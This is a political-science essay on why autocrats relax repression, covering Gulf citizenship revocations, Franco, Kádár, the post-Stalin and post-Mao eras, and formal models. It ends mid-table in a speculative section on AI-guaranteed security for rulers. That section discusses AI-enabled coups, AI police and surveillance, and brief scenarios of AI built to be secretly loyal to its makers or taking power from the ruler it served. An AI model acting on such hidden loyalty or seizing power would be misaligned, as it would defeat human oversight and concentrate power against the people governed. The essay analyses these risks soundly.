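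Kuwait has used this power on a large scale. On 26 April 2026 the emir stripped more than 1,200 people of their nationality in one decree and gave no reasons. An amendment two weeks earlier had allowed the government to revoke nationality whenever "the supreme interests of the state" required it. Many of these people may have had nothing to do with politics, but others who have lost their nationality clearly did. In 2025 the authorities revoked the nationality of Fawaz Al-Kathiri, a critic living in Britain. In May 2026, after he had published videos about the war, they also revoked the nationality of his father and of everyone who had acquired it through his father. Two residents told Amnesty that the revocations had made people afraid to speak.

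Bahrain revoked the nationality of 69 people on 27 April 2026. All were Shia of Iranian descent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026). Thirty-three were children, the youngest 19 days old, and at least 46 of the 69 became stateless. One family had held Bahraini nationality for more than a century. The next day parliament approved a decree that barred court challenges to such decisions.

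A count of political prisoners would not include people who were stripped of their citizenship and expelled. One of them, whom Amnesty calls Ali, had reposted a video of an Iranian strike on an American base and removed it about three hours later. In March the police accepted his explanation, and he signed a pledge of loyalty. In April he learned that he had lost his citizenship. Officials told him they were "just following orders", and in May they expelled him and his family. Human Rights Watch found that attempts to send people to Iran failed and that Turkey sent others back, though Al-Monitor's *Stateless and forced into exile, Bahraini families stuck in limbo* (2026) describes a young father who had to leave for Iran with his wife and three-month-old daughter.

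Foreign workers have even less protection. They make up more than half of Bahrain's 1.6 million people and close to nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the UAE. Their right to stay normally depends on a job with an employer who sponsors them, although several states have loosened the rules in recent years. Governments can cancel their visas, so they can usually remove them without a trial. Dubai deported dozens of construction workers after a strike in 2013. In 1990, when Yemen declined to support the campaign against Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia withdrew the privileges of Yemeni workers, and about 800,000 had to leave within months. After Kuwait's liberation in 1991, its government drove out most of the remaining Palestinians because their leaders had sided with Iraq.

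The Gulf's reputation for mildness survived this mass expulsion because the victims were foreigners. If they had been citizens, it would have been a notorious act of repression. The reputation rests largely on how these states treat their citizens, mainly those who keep out of politics, and citizens are a minority in most of these states.

### Fear and generosity

Gulf rulers have mostly spent money to keep the peace when they felt threatened. Sultan Said of Oman did not share the country's oil wealth, but his son Qaboos did because he feared revolution. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced his enormous spending only after protesters had overthrown the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Elsewhere, rulers who felt safe enough to ignore their people, such as Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, often did so.

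Security helps to explain why the richer monarchies have killed so few citizens. A government that has bought most people's acceptance faces few critics and can jail them, pardon them or send them abroad. Bahrain, with less money and a population its rulers distrust, has used violence far more often than Qatar. But even the most secure dynasties still punish critics. Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati blogger and human rights campaigner, has been in solitary confinement since March 2017 and is serving sentences that total 25 years, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, although few rulers have less to fear from a blogger than the UAE's ruling families. In Davenport's terms, they run a tame state, and they have not relaxed repression further despite half a century of security.

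Oman's continued welfare spending could still favour the secure-ruler reading. The country's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but its sultans have gone on paying for schools and hospitals. If fear was the only reason for the spending, it should have shrunk when the danger passed. Eibl and Hertog argue that it survived because welfare is hard to withdraw, as people who lose a benefit have a reason to organise. On that account, the sultans kept spending because cuts could still have caused unrest.

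## What made these governments relax

Bahrain's rulers eased repression after unrest had died down, whereas Stalin's heirs eased it when they had most reason to fear one another. The table compares the five cases on factors that might explain such differences. The last row covers only Bahrain because repression rose and fell more clearly there than in the other Gulf monarchies.

| Case | Same ruler or successor? | Did security rise first? | Reason to relax | Who benefited | What stayed forbidden | Did repression return? |
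|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Same ruler | Yes, more than ten years earlier | Complaints from the Church, and the wish to join the European Economic Community | Newspapers and their readers, and strikers and pamphleteers, who mostly got civilian trials | Opposition parties, free unions, most strikes | Yes, from 1968, but far below the level of the 1940s |
| Hungary | Same ruler | Against the population, yes, from 1957. Against party rivals, only just before the amnesty | Western trade, a normal seat at the UN, willing workers | Most prisoners of 1956, specialists outside the party | Rival parties, open discussion of 1956 | No, but no comparable threat appeared until the late 1980s |
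| Soviet Union | Successors | No, the new leaders feared one another and the police | Protection for the leaders themselves, and the cost of the camps | Thieves and other ordinary offenders, then political prisoners, and leaders who lost power struggles | Organised opposition, strikes, criticism of the system | Partly, in 1957, 1962 and the 1970s |
| China | Successors | Partly, since the arrest of the Gang of Four removed dangerous rivals | Protection for officials, and economic recovery | Purged officials, "rightists", families with bad class labels, peasants | Rival parties, wall posters, independent movements | Yes, from 1979 against critics and on a large scale in 1989 |
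| Bahrain | New ruler in 2001, same ruler in 2024 | Yes, both times | Winning over the opposition in 2001, less clear in 2024 | Political prisoners and exiles | Any challenge to the dynasty's control | Yes, in 2011 and 2026 |

### Opportunity and reason

As the instrumental view predicts, the rulers in all five cases had little to fear from the population when they began to relax repression. But the calm often began long before the relaxation, by more than ten years in Spain and by a quarter of a century in China's treatment of landlords. Stalin's camps grew despite the calm. If safety was itself a reason to relax, these rulers were very slow to act on it.

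Rulers mostly relaxed repression first for people who were useful to them or expensive to hold. If they had relaxed simply because they felt safe, they should have started with the people who had become most harmless. China compensated officials and former capitalists but not peasants, and the Soviet government released thieves first because the camps that held them lost money. Danger mattered more in deciding whom to leave out, such as the Hungarian fighters who had killed Soviet soldiers. The Chinese landlords are an exception, because they were neither dangerous nor especially useful, and a change of belief better explains why they benefited.

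A simple inequality shows the difference between an opportunity to relax and a reason to do so. A ruler who weighs the matter coolly will relax if

G > d × C

where G is what he gains by relaxing, d is how much relaxing would raise his chance of losing power, and C is what losing power would cost him. Security makes d small. If d is zero, any gain at all is enough. But if G is zero too, he has no reason to change anything, however safe he is, and if he enjoys cruelty or believes in a programme that requires it, G is negative. The instrumental view usually takes for granted that G is positive, because repression costs money and trouble. In these five cases, that saving was seldom enough until something else was added to it. Chuliá's account of Franco's press law has the same structure, since she requires both less fear of losing power and a need to change.

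The inequality also applies to Stalin's heirs, who relaxed repression while they feared one another. They did not expect a popular uprising, so d was small, and their mutual fear increased G. Rulers can therefore have a reason to relax repression when they fear that rivals would use it against them.

### Where the reasons came from

New rulers began the relaxation in the Soviet Union, China and Bahrain, and a new sultan built Oman's schools. A ruler who ends a persecution he ordered has to admit that he jailed or killed people for nothing, and his subordinates can hardly suggest ending it without accusing him. A successor can blame his predecessor. He also has posts to fill and often has few followers of his own, so grateful former prisoners may be useful to him. He may also hold different beliefs.

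A succession makes a change of policy more likely, but the new ruler may be harsher or milder. Hua Guofeng and Mohammed bin Salman both punished critics severely after they took over. Repression can also ease without a succession, as it did under Franco and Kádár. Historians who choose cases because repression fell will mostly miss the successions after which it rose.

Governments had the strongest reason to relax repression when it had struck the ruling group itself. In the Soviet Union and China, officials had watched colleagues disappear and could imagine being next. They were relieved when the danger to them eased, but this did not oblige them to protect anyone else, and Soviet troops shot strikers at Novocherkassk in 1962. Elites also lack this reason to relax repression where the secret police have left them alone, as was broadly true in Franco's Spain.

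The other reasons were needs that rulers could not easily meet by force. One was the need for labour. Frightened people will dig a canal, but they are less good at running a factory. The need for labour explains who benefited from the relaxation better than it explains when the relaxation happened.

Foreign acceptance had a narrower effect. Condemnation from abroad failed in Spain in 1946 and in Hungary in 1958, when it was most intense. Outsiders had more success once the regime wanted something from them, but even then they won minor concessions, such as a civilian court in place of a military one or an amnesty for men who were no longer dangerous.

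There is little sign in the five cases that any leader relaxed repression in order to be better informed. In theory, a dictator should want freer speech so that he can learn what his officials and subjects are hiding from him. Some of Franco's officials did worry that Spaniards were getting their news from foreign radio, but they were concerned with what the public heard rather than what the government knew.

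Consent is the most general of these needs. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, whom Chuliá quotes, argued in 1930 that every ruler has depended on public opinion. Even a ruler who governs through janissaries, the slave soldiers of the Ottoman sultans, depends on what they think of him and on what everyone else thinks of them. Ortega's argument applies well to Bahrain in 2001, when a new emir wanted the opposition's acceptance, but less well to Bahrain ten years later, when he relied on Saudi soldiers for support that his subjects would not give.

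### Wintrobe's tinpots and totalitarians

In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), the economist Ronald Wintrobe built a formal model of how dictators choose their level of repression. The model distinguishes two types of dictator by their goals. A "tinpot" wants to spend as little as possible on staying in office and the rest on himself; Wintrobe's examples are palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts. A totalitarian wants as much power over the population as he can get.

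Tinpot and totalitarian rulers both get their power from repression and loyalty. Islam and Winer (2001), in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, describe loyalty as trust in the ruler. He can build it up like capital, by handing out jobs and favours, or use it up.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a tinpot's power equals loyalty plus repression, and he needs 100 units of power to survive.

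| | Loyalty | Repression | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Loyalty rises | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| He adjusts | 80 | 20 | 100 |

When loyalty to the ruler rises to 80, perhaps because people credit him with a growing economy, he has 20 more units of power than he needs. He would always rather spend money on himself than on repression, so this security gives him a reason to relax, and he cuts repression to 20.

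In the full model, loyalty and repression do not replace each other one for one. The less repression a ruler has left, the more extra loyalty he needs before he can give up another unit of it. Suppose, for example, that power equals loyalty multiplied by repression, and that the tinpot needs 2,400, which is 60 × 40. If loyalty rises by 20, he can cut repression by only 10, since 80 × 30 is also 2,400. If loyalty falls by 20, he must raise repression by 20, to 60. These numbers are not Wintrobe's, but his model has the same asymmetry, so even a tinpot raises repression more in bad times than he lowers it in good ones.

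Loyalty also depends on repression, which increases it up to a moderate level because links with the opposition become more dangerous and people find it safer to support the ruler. A tinpot who cuts repression therefore loses some of the loyalty that made the cut possible. Beyond that level, more repression reduces loyalty, since even people who try to be loyal may expect to be punished.

In Wintrobe's model, a totalitarian increases repression until any more would lose him more power through disloyalty than it gained. If the economy improves and people become more loyal, he can repress more before reaching that point, and he does. The model also includes two rarer types. A tyrant wants maximum power but lacks a mass party or similar means of creating loyalty, and a "timocrat" wants his people to be well off. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, Wintrobe (2001) expects good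 economic times to make tinpots and timocrats milder, and totalitarians and tyrants harsher.

This theory explains Stalin's last years. Wintrobe classes the regimes of Stalin and Mao as totalitarian, so greater security should have made them more repressive. Repression fell when men with other aims replaced the two leaders. The explanation can easily become circular, because one of Wintrobe's ways of telling the types of regime apart is to see how repression responds to growth, which assumes the result. Islam and Winer refused to use that test for this reason.

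They tested the theory on 128 countries between 1967 and 1992. They classified each country by how free it was in 1988, counting the least free as totalitarian, the most free as democratic and the rest as tinpot, a method they admit is rather ad hoc. Since nobody has good figures for loyalty, they looked at how freedom changed with economic growth. Shrinking economies made tinpot regimes more repressive, as the theory predicts. Growth should have made them freer, but in some versions of the test it made them less free. Totalitarian regimes behaved more as expected, with growth reducing freedom. The idea that an ordinary dictator becomes milder when things go well for him is therefore the least supported part of the theory, and it is the part the instrumental view most depends on. The test is indirect, though, because growth is only one source of loyalty, which is itself only one source of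 security.

China relaxed repression after Mao, but the history does not show that economic growth caused it. The party exonerated most of Mao's victims early, before the boom had made anyone rich. Wintrobe (1998) wrote that two decades of rapid growth had brought "not the slightest relaxation of repression there". Caplan (1999), in a review, rightly replied that Mao's successors had sharply curtailed the horrors of the Cultural Revolution. Wintrobe's claim is more defensible for the 1980s, which ended with troops shooting protesters in Beijing.

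Caplan objects more broadly that the model treats politics as a series of profitable exchanges. One citizen's support makes almost no difference to whether a ruler survives, so people who support him are often expressing what they believe. Rulers may do the same. Wintrobe himself concedes, in discussing genocide, that the hated group is obviously not the real enemy and that attacking it brings no satisfaction, only more hatred. A ruler who persecutes a minority out of hatred fits neither of the model's types, the tinpot who saves money or the totalitarian who accumulates power, so the model offers little insight into how security would affect his behavior.

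Every type of dictator also has trouble knowing how loyal his subjects are, because people who fear punishment pretend to support him. Wintrobe calls the resulting insecurity the "Dictator's Dilemma". In the toy example, suppose the tinpot knows only that loyalty is between 60 and 80. If a mistake would get him killed, he will plan for 60 and keep repression at 40, even if loyalty is actually 80.

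### Confidence and signs of decline

In *Conceding and Thriving*, the political scientists Dan Slater and Wong (2012) argue that some very strong ruling parties accepted democracy because they expected to win free elections. The usual account is that dictators accept democracy when they are about to be overthrown. Free elections are a larger concession than relaxing repression, but the study is still relevant because it distinguishes a regime's confidence from the pressure that makes it act.

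They think this requires three things. First, the party must be much stronger than its opponents, usually because it has long controlled a capable state and can point to economic success. Second, it must receive a clear signal that it is past its peak, which can be a bad election result, an economic crisis, protests that question its right to rule, or a foreign patron's threat to withdraw support. In Taiwan and South Korea, for example, the ruling parties lost ground in elections in the early 1980s, even though these were heavily rigged in their favour. Third, the party's top leaders must decide that reform is the better way to keep power.

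Slater and Wong call the best moment for reform the "bittersweet spot", when a ruling party is declining slowly but can still hope to win an election. In South Korea in 1987, for example, the party that had run the dictatorship won the presidency with Roh Tae-woo, a former general, as its candidate. A party at the height of its power sees no need to concede anything. One that has waited too long expects to lose an election and perhaps to face revenge, so it must either accept defeat or turn to force.

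According to the opening chapter of their later book, *Democracy through Strength*, such leaders need to be confident that they will do well in elections and that the country will stay stable. The chapter adds that strong regimes under no pressure are "highly unlikely to change course". The five cases suggest something similar about relaxation, especially Franco's long delay over the press law. In the inequality, strength reduces d, while a sign of decline increases G by making the old system look less worth keeping.

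The comparison with parties that concede elections is limited, because those parties hope to escape the resentment that dictatorship causes, while a ruler who only relaxes repression remains a dictator and a target. The theory's key terms are also easier to apply in hindsight, when a party that reformed and won can be called confident and one that reformed and lost power can be said to have waited too long. Slater and Wong, for example, count Indonesia as reform from strength, though they expect readers to dispute this. President B. J. Habibie conceded free elections in 1999 after an economic collapse had discredited his predecessor, Suharto, and that looks a lot like weakness. But the ruling party survived, and it had joined every coalition government up to the time they wrote.

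They have a partial answer, because they also look at regimes that conceded nothing. They argue that Malaysia's ruling party missed the right moment to concede in 1998, partly because the warning was ambiguous and partly because its leader was unusually inclined to use force. Singapore's party had only mild setbacks in 2011 and might not see any need to act. China's party holds no competitive national elections, so it cannot easily tell whether it is declining or whether it would win one. The later book calls China before 1989 "too weak to concede". If that is right, a more confident party might have responded differently to the student protests that year.

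### How past repression feeds more of it

A ruler's security depends on how likely he is to lose power and on what would happen to him if he did, which the instrumental view tends not to distinguish. Repression can reduce his chance of losing power while making the loss much worse for him. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) model this problem.

In one model, leaders and challengers fight for power repeatedly, and the winner of each struggle decides whether to execute the loser. An execution makes a challenge in the next round less likely, but it also gives the winner a reputation for killing. If he later loses power, the new ruler will execute him for fear that he might return and do the same. A leader who has killed before also has no reputation for mercy left to protect, so he executes every later challenger who fails.

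The fear of losing then affects whom the leader listens to. He appoints an adviser to tell him whether he is in danger. A competent adviser gives better warnings, but he also knows when the leader is really vulnerable and can safely sell him out by telling him that all is well. The adviser who has seen danger betrays the leader only if the opposition offers him more than

R* = w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

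Here w is the adviser's reward for loyalty, π is the punishment for a failed betrayal, q is the chance that the leader is vulnerable in any given period, and θ is the chance that the adviser reads the situation correctly. If q = 0.5, w = 1 and π = 3, a mediocre adviser with θ = 0.6 betrays the leader only for a reward above about 3.7, while an excellent one with θ = 0.9 will do so for anything above about 1.4, because he can be almost sure that the leader will fall. The more a leader fears losing power, the more he prefers mediocre advisers, and the more often he makes serious mistakes. Egorov and Sonin suggest that this is how Vladimir Putin came to order the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

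In the model, a ruler who has killed might never feel safe enough to stop, because his past has increased C in the inequality above, so even a tiny d is alarming. When a ruler or challenger with a record of killing dies, the next contest may be between people who have no such record, and the killing may stop, which is another reason a change of ruler matters. Rivals in the model can also spare one another indefinitely. This restraint survives in more circumstances when the loser's fate is worse, because everyone then has more to lose by starting to kill. The Soviet leaders of the 1950s seem to have reasoned in roughly this way.

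But they do not fit the model exactly. The model does not cover a struggle between two people who both have a record of killing, such as Khrushchev's fight with Molotov. In the model, a bad reputation is also permanent. But Khrushchev, who had earned one, spared the losers in 1957, and his colleagues spared him in 1964. Leaders can apparently repair a bad reputation by behaving differently, at least if their colleagues also want the change.

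Franco is also hard to explain with Egorov and Sonin's model. They point out that he appointed competent economic reformers from 1957, after a drastic fall in repression, which fits the link they draw between less repression and better advice. But he was the same man with the same record, so the model implies he should have stayed frightened and badly advised. The model is about killing rivals for power, and it fits quarrels within a ruling group better than the mass repression of peasants or strikers. Egorov and Sonin list Kádár, like Deng, among leaders who came back from disgrace. That experience did not stop him from executing rebels after 1956, though he was later merciful to defeated rivals in his own party.

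### The missing cases

We selected the five cases because repression fell in them, so they are useful for studying how relaxation happens but a poor guide to how often security produces it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 50 dictators came to feel safe and five of them relaxed. A historian who studied only those five would find that all of them had felt safe first, and might conclude that safety makes rulers less repressive, even though the other 45 did not relax.

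North Korea is the most obvious example of a long-lasting autocracy that has not relaxed. One family has ruled it since 1948, Kim Il-sung for almost 46 years, followed by his son and his grandson. According to the Wilson Center, people discussed the regime's possible collapse in the 1990s, but it faced no popular revolution or military coup in the next twenty years. *The Logic of the North Korean Dictatorship* (Wintrobe 2011) describes it as particularly repressive, with no legal opposition, closed media and a sprawling penal system. In the 1950s the regime sorted citizens by family background into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes. It later expanded the system to 51 groups, 29 of them hostile, whereas China gave up its class labels in 1979.

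Supporters of the instrumental view can reply, with some evidence, that the Kims have never felt safe. The Soviet bloc collapsed around 1990, China turned towards capitalism, South Korea grew rich, and Kim Il-sung died in 1994. In a later paper, Wintrobe argues that these shocks threatened the regime's stability. Kim's son, Kim Jong-il, responded by giving the army control over much of the country, mainly, in Wintrobe's view, to guard against enemies at home. One of the historian Andrei Lankov's lectures in *The Mystery of North Korea* is titled "The Big Fears of a Small Dictatorship".

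This reply works better for the years after 1990 than for the decades before. Wintrobe calls the original regime stable, and its economy, by official figures at least, kept pace with South Korea's until about the 1980s. Lankov describes its control over daily life as almost unparalleled in history. Kim Il-sung may have been afraid even then, but showing that would require evidence other than the repression itself. North Korea also shows that a change of ruler is not enough to bring relaxation. In both successions, the new leader inherited his father's doctrine and, unlike Deng, had not been among the victims, so he had no reason to condemn his father's verdicts.

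Regimes that relaxed and then fell are missing too. Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed* (1999), a review of Wintrobe's book, reports his view that the Shah of Iran made the classic mistake of a tinpot dictator when he responded to a worsening economy by relaxing repression. A revolution overthrew him in 1979. Rulers like him tend to drop out of the count because their regimes did not last, so the survivors look secure partly because the insecure ones are gone. The five cases therefore cannot show that rulers relax only when they are safe.

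A fair sample would include every dictatorship that had killed or jailed people on a large scale, whatever it did later. Researchers would have to judge how safe each ruler felt before they looked at how repression changed. They would then follow each regime for the same length of time, perhaps twenty years, and record whether it relaxed, stayed the same, grew harsher or fell. They would compare penalties for the same act as well as counting prisoners. They would also need to record changes of ruler, foreign protection and the regime's need for skilled workers, because any of these might explain a difference that seemed to come from the ruler's sense of security.

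Studies of related questions have already done parts of this. Slater and Wong's book covers all twelve countries they count as "developmental Asia", including those that stayed autocratic, and Eibl and Hertog compared oil states that had faced threats with ones that had not. How secure a government felt would be much harder to measure. Historians can read the minutes of Hungarian and Soviet leadership meetings largely because those regimes fell. The most secure and secretive dictatorships leave the fewest such records, so the cases that would best test the instrumental view are the hardest to include.

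## Would security guaranteed by AI bring the same relaxation?

Every ruler in the five cases needed other people to keep him in power. Franco relied on an army and the Church, Kádár relied on Soviet troops, and the Al Khalifa could call on Saudi soldiers when their own police could not cope. AI-guaranteed security is a hypothetical condition in which loyal AI systems protect the ruler so well that subjects, subordinates and rivals have practically no chance of removing him.

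AI systems that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would free a ruler from depending on any of them, according to Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he says that an aspiring autocrat now has to give his helpers an ideology, or at least an excuse, because officials have some scruples and soldiers may refuse to break the law for him. Even after a successful coup, he needs the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

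No existing ruler is close to having security guaranteed by AI. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that Iran's AI-driven street cameras did not keep millions of people from protesting in January 2026, and that the government survived by killing protesters, possibly more than 30,000. Better AI might still fail a ruler. Its makers could have made it secretly loyal to themselves, a rival could hack it, or it could help him take power and then replace him. Even if it were loyal, he might never be sure of that, and a ruler who suspects his own guards feels no safer than Stalin did. If he were safe and knew it, d in the inequality G > d × C would be zero, and the outcome would depend on G, what he would gain by relaxing repression.

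### The case for optimism

In a 2026 online debate, two writers on AI safety discussed whether obedient superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) would be more dangerous if one person controlled it or if many people did. Both preferred that nobody build it, but one thought that rule by a single person would probably turn out well.

The optimist's argument starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than harm, and that powerful people are only modestly worse than average. Rulers have done terrible things mainly for practical reasons. Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo. Russian nobles squeezed their serfs for income, and treated some of them worst when facing ruin themselves. Many monarchs could expect torture or death if they lost their thrones. More people died from rulers' ignorance than from their malice, because subordinates lied to them.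 One Soviet party boss promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output was crippled for years.

The optimist argues that "secure power probably purifies", because superintelligent AI would remove all these causes. The ruler would have no rival to fear and no use for forced labour, and his adviser would know the truth. He could make everyone rich by giving an order, so generosity would cost him almost nothing. With nothing left to defend, he would hear criticism, think about it and become a better person over decades or centuries.

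The optimist puts the chance of a good or very good result at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that a truly horrible person ends up in control at 1 to 10 per cent. The optimist acknowledges that these are guesses, since no ruler has ever been in this position. The historical support is also thin, because everything the optimist knew about Russian serfdom came from asking two AI models.

The argument is right about forced labour, since a ruler with robots would not need prisoners to build Arctic railways. But practical motives do not explain everything in the five cases. Mao's government kept punishing former landlords for 25 years after they lost their land. Kádár's courts kept sending people to be hanged for almost five years, even though his rule had a Soviet guarantee that the rebels could not have broken.

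The other debater replied that rulers treat people worse the less power those people have. Leopold was good to the Belgians while his agents brutalised the Congolese, although his rule was equally secure in both places. The optimist can answer that only the Congolese had rubber to collect, but the early United States mistreated Native Americans even though it hardly needed their labour. Settlers wanted their land, and a ruler with grand plans might want everyone's land.

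Readers of the debate raised other problems. One doubted that comfort improves people, because moral progress often begins with discontent, which a ruler who could have any entertainment he liked might never feel. This reader thought that a three-year-old who got whatever it asked for from an AI, and met no difficulty it had not requested, would probably not grow into a good adult. A ruler could ask the AI to improve him, but he could just as easily ask first for a different change to his mind that left him never wanting to improve. The AI might also steer him towards moral philosophy or Scientology, depending on how its makers had trained it.

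The optimist responded that the ruler need not improve, because a ruler who wishes people even slightly more good than harm has only to tell the AI to look after them. This argument is better than the one about purification because it does not require centuries of reflection, but it depends much more on who the ruler is and on whether other wishes matter more to him than a slight goodwill towards strangers.

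Another reader observed that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might try to control culture in order to be admired. The optimist accepted that this worry would remain, but thought the easiest way to win people's good opinion would be to give them what they want. The optimist conceded that a ruler could also have the AI engineer their admiration. Ferrero would have recognised this problem, because AI could protect a usurper from everyone who rejects his right to rule but could not make their acceptance sincere. If the AI answered his questions honestly, he could also learn from it who despised him.

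### Popular threats and the ruler's own police

Rebels and protesters gave past rulers a reason to repress and sometimes a reason to make concessions. Oman's sultan built schools while he was fighting a revolt, and Bahrain's emir freed prisoners to win over an opposition that had rioted for years. AI-guaranteed security would remove both reasons. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force once machines did the work and the fighting, because people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

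The ruler might then have little need for prisons. Davidson expects a president with a robot army to use no more force than necessary, since he would still benefit from being seen as legitimate. The drones would probably make protesters go home without shooting them all. Protesters would then face a lighter penalty than they did for the same act in Beijing in 1989, which by that measure would be a real relaxation. But people would give up because they knew they could not win. Residual fear comes from terror that people remember, whereas this kind of obedience might require only a convincing display of what the machines could do. The ruler would also have to watch people closely enough to send the drones in time, and surveillance is itself a form of repression.

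An AI police force would worry a ruler less than the human police worried Stalin's heirs. It would have no career to advance by finding enemies, and it would not torture suspects on its own initiative. It would also carry out orders that a human officer might quietly ignore. Even human enforcers who are willing to carry out repression have some bargaining power. Scholars have described a "punisher's dilemma", in which a government facing stronger opposition must pay its agents more to suppress it, and so may be unable to make its threats of punishment believable. A ruler with loyal machines would not have this problem.

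Officials would lose the most from the change. In the Soviet Union and China, they relaxed repression largely to protect themselves, and they could insist on it because the country could not run without them. If AI ran the country and obeyed one man, they would have nothing to bargain with. A small group that shared control of the AI might still reach a bargain like the Soviet one. The optimist in the debate also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than a single ruler. But Stalin's heirs, who spared one another, still had troops fire on strikers, so such a bargain might protect only its members.

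### Cost, labour and foreign approval

The expense of the Soviet camps helped persuade Beria to release thieves. AI could watch prisoners, read messages and follow people through cities for very little money, so it would make repression cheap as well as generosity. Optimists consider only the lower cost of generosity. When both cost next to nothing, the ruler has no financial reason to choose either, so he will choose whichever he prefers.

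Rulers would also need workers less. Skill gave some protection to Hungary's non-communist engineers and China's former capitalists, and such people would lose it if AI could do their jobs better. But nobody would have an economic reason to work serfs or prisoners to exhaustion.

Foreign governments won small concessions from Franco and Kádár when those rulers wanted trade or membership of an international body. Whether they could do so again depends on how many powers are left. If one ruler dominated the world, there would be no foreign opinion to consider. If several AI-equipped states survived, each might still want something from the others, such as chips, minerals or recognition. They would also be rivals, and the debate's pessimist expects them to compete so hard that the rulers who spent least on ordinary people would prevail. Rivalry would give foreigners some influence, but it would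 also make each ruler consider again whether treating people well would weaken the state against its rivals.

### Whether the ruler would still need the truth

*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models the choice facing a ruler in Wintrobe's Dictator's Dilemma, where he cannot tell whether his subjects' support is sincere. Its example is Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, who expected applause from a Bucharest crowd in December 1989, looked shocked when it jeered, and was dead four days later.

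In the model, the ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. They share a starting estimate, p, of the chance that he is popular. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression because people become afraid to boo. After hearing cheers, both sides put the chance that he is really popular at

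p / [p + (1 − p)q]

The ruler can then call out the security forces, which is costly but keeps him in power, or trust the cheers and save the expense. If he trusts the cheers, the opposition must decide whether he looks weak enough to challenge. He falls only if he is unpopular, has not called out the forces and faces a challenge. Repression makes the cheers less informative, and it also makes the security forces cheaper to use, since a police state already has them on the payroll.

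The table applies the formula to invented numbers. Power is worth 1 to the ruler, p is 0.3, and the opposition acts if it puts the chance that he is unpopular above 0.4.

| Regime | Chance that crowds cheer an unpopular ruler (q) | Chance that he is popular, given cheers | Value of power after paying for the security forces | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | The opposition believes the cheers and stays at home |
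| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.3 | He gambles on his popularity, and the opposition challenges him |
| Harsh | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.8 | He calls out the forces, whether he needs them or not |

The mild ruler faces no dilemma because people can believe what they hear. This gives a dictator at least one reason to prefer a freer country. But better information does not always make him milder. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, the ruler can also hold managed elections, which can persuade the opposition that he is popular even if he sometimes cheats. He may then repress more than he would have dared to without the elections.

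AI-guaranteed security would raise the fourth column to 1 in every row, because loyal machines would protect the ruler at no noticeable cost. He would never have to gamble, so he would not need to know what people thought. Honest information would still make him more competent, and the optimist is right that he could get it by asking, but he would no longer lose his life if he refused to ask.

Before AI could protect a ruler this completely, he might have a reason to let people speak. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in which frightened citizens hide what they think, so the data for training the ruler's AI contain less useful information and the AI performs worse. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a related "calibration dilemma". A system that looks for dissidents needs a threshold for calling someone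 risky. A low threshold sweeps up harmless people and angers them, but raising it means missing real opponents.

If one person in ten thousand is a real threat and an AI system judges 99 per cent of people correctly, then in a city of a million it will find 99 of the 100 real threats but also accuse 9,999 innocent people. A system that wrongly accused only one innocent person in a million would produce about one false alarm in the same city, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can solve this problem. Their other objections are harder to answer with accuracy alone, because people learn what the system looks for and avoid it, and officials adjust their reports to please their superiors.

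China's pandemic controls show how such errors can hurt an ordinary autocracy. Officials used phone codes to decide who could travel or leave home, and in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of angry bank depositors red to keep them from protesting. Anger at the controls grew until demonstrations broke out in several cities that November. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions, though the police detained some of the demonstrators. Public anger had helped bring about the relaxation, but a ruler with AI-guaranteed security could ignore it. He could leave dissidents alone or lock up all 10,098 suspects, because neither the dissidents nor the suspects' families could hurt him.

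### After the ruler dies

Relaxation in the Soviet Union and China began after a ruler died, but under AI-guaranteed security a ruler's death might change very little. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI systems could preserve a leader's values permanently. The AI would feel no relief when he died, and it would not need to win supporters by freeing his prisoners. If medicine let him live for centuries, as the optimist's long reflection seems to assume, no successor would take over.

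Under AI-guaranteed security, relaxation would depend on one ruler changing his mind, which is probably the greatest difference from the historical cases. Such a change is possible, since Franco and Kádár both grew milder in office, but the bishops were pressing Franco, and Kádár wanted things that foreigners could refuse him. Terror on the scale of Stalin's or Mao's ended only under new leaders.

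### Neither terror nor favours

Wintrobe's distinction between repression and loyalty helps to show what might follow. In the earlier toy example, a ruler who wanted only to stay in office needed 100 units of power and got 60 from loyalty, which he bought with jobs and favours, and 40 from repression. Let A stand for the security that AI gives him, so that

power = loyalty + repression + A

He can now cut loyalty or repression, whichever he would rather do without. The numbers are invented and illustrate the logic only.

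| A | If he cuts repression first | If he cuts favours first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loyalty 60, repression 40 | Loyalty 60, repression 40 |
| 50 | Loyalty 50, repression 0 | Loyalty 10, repression 40 |
| 100 | Loyalty 0, repression 0 | Loyalty 0, repression 0 |

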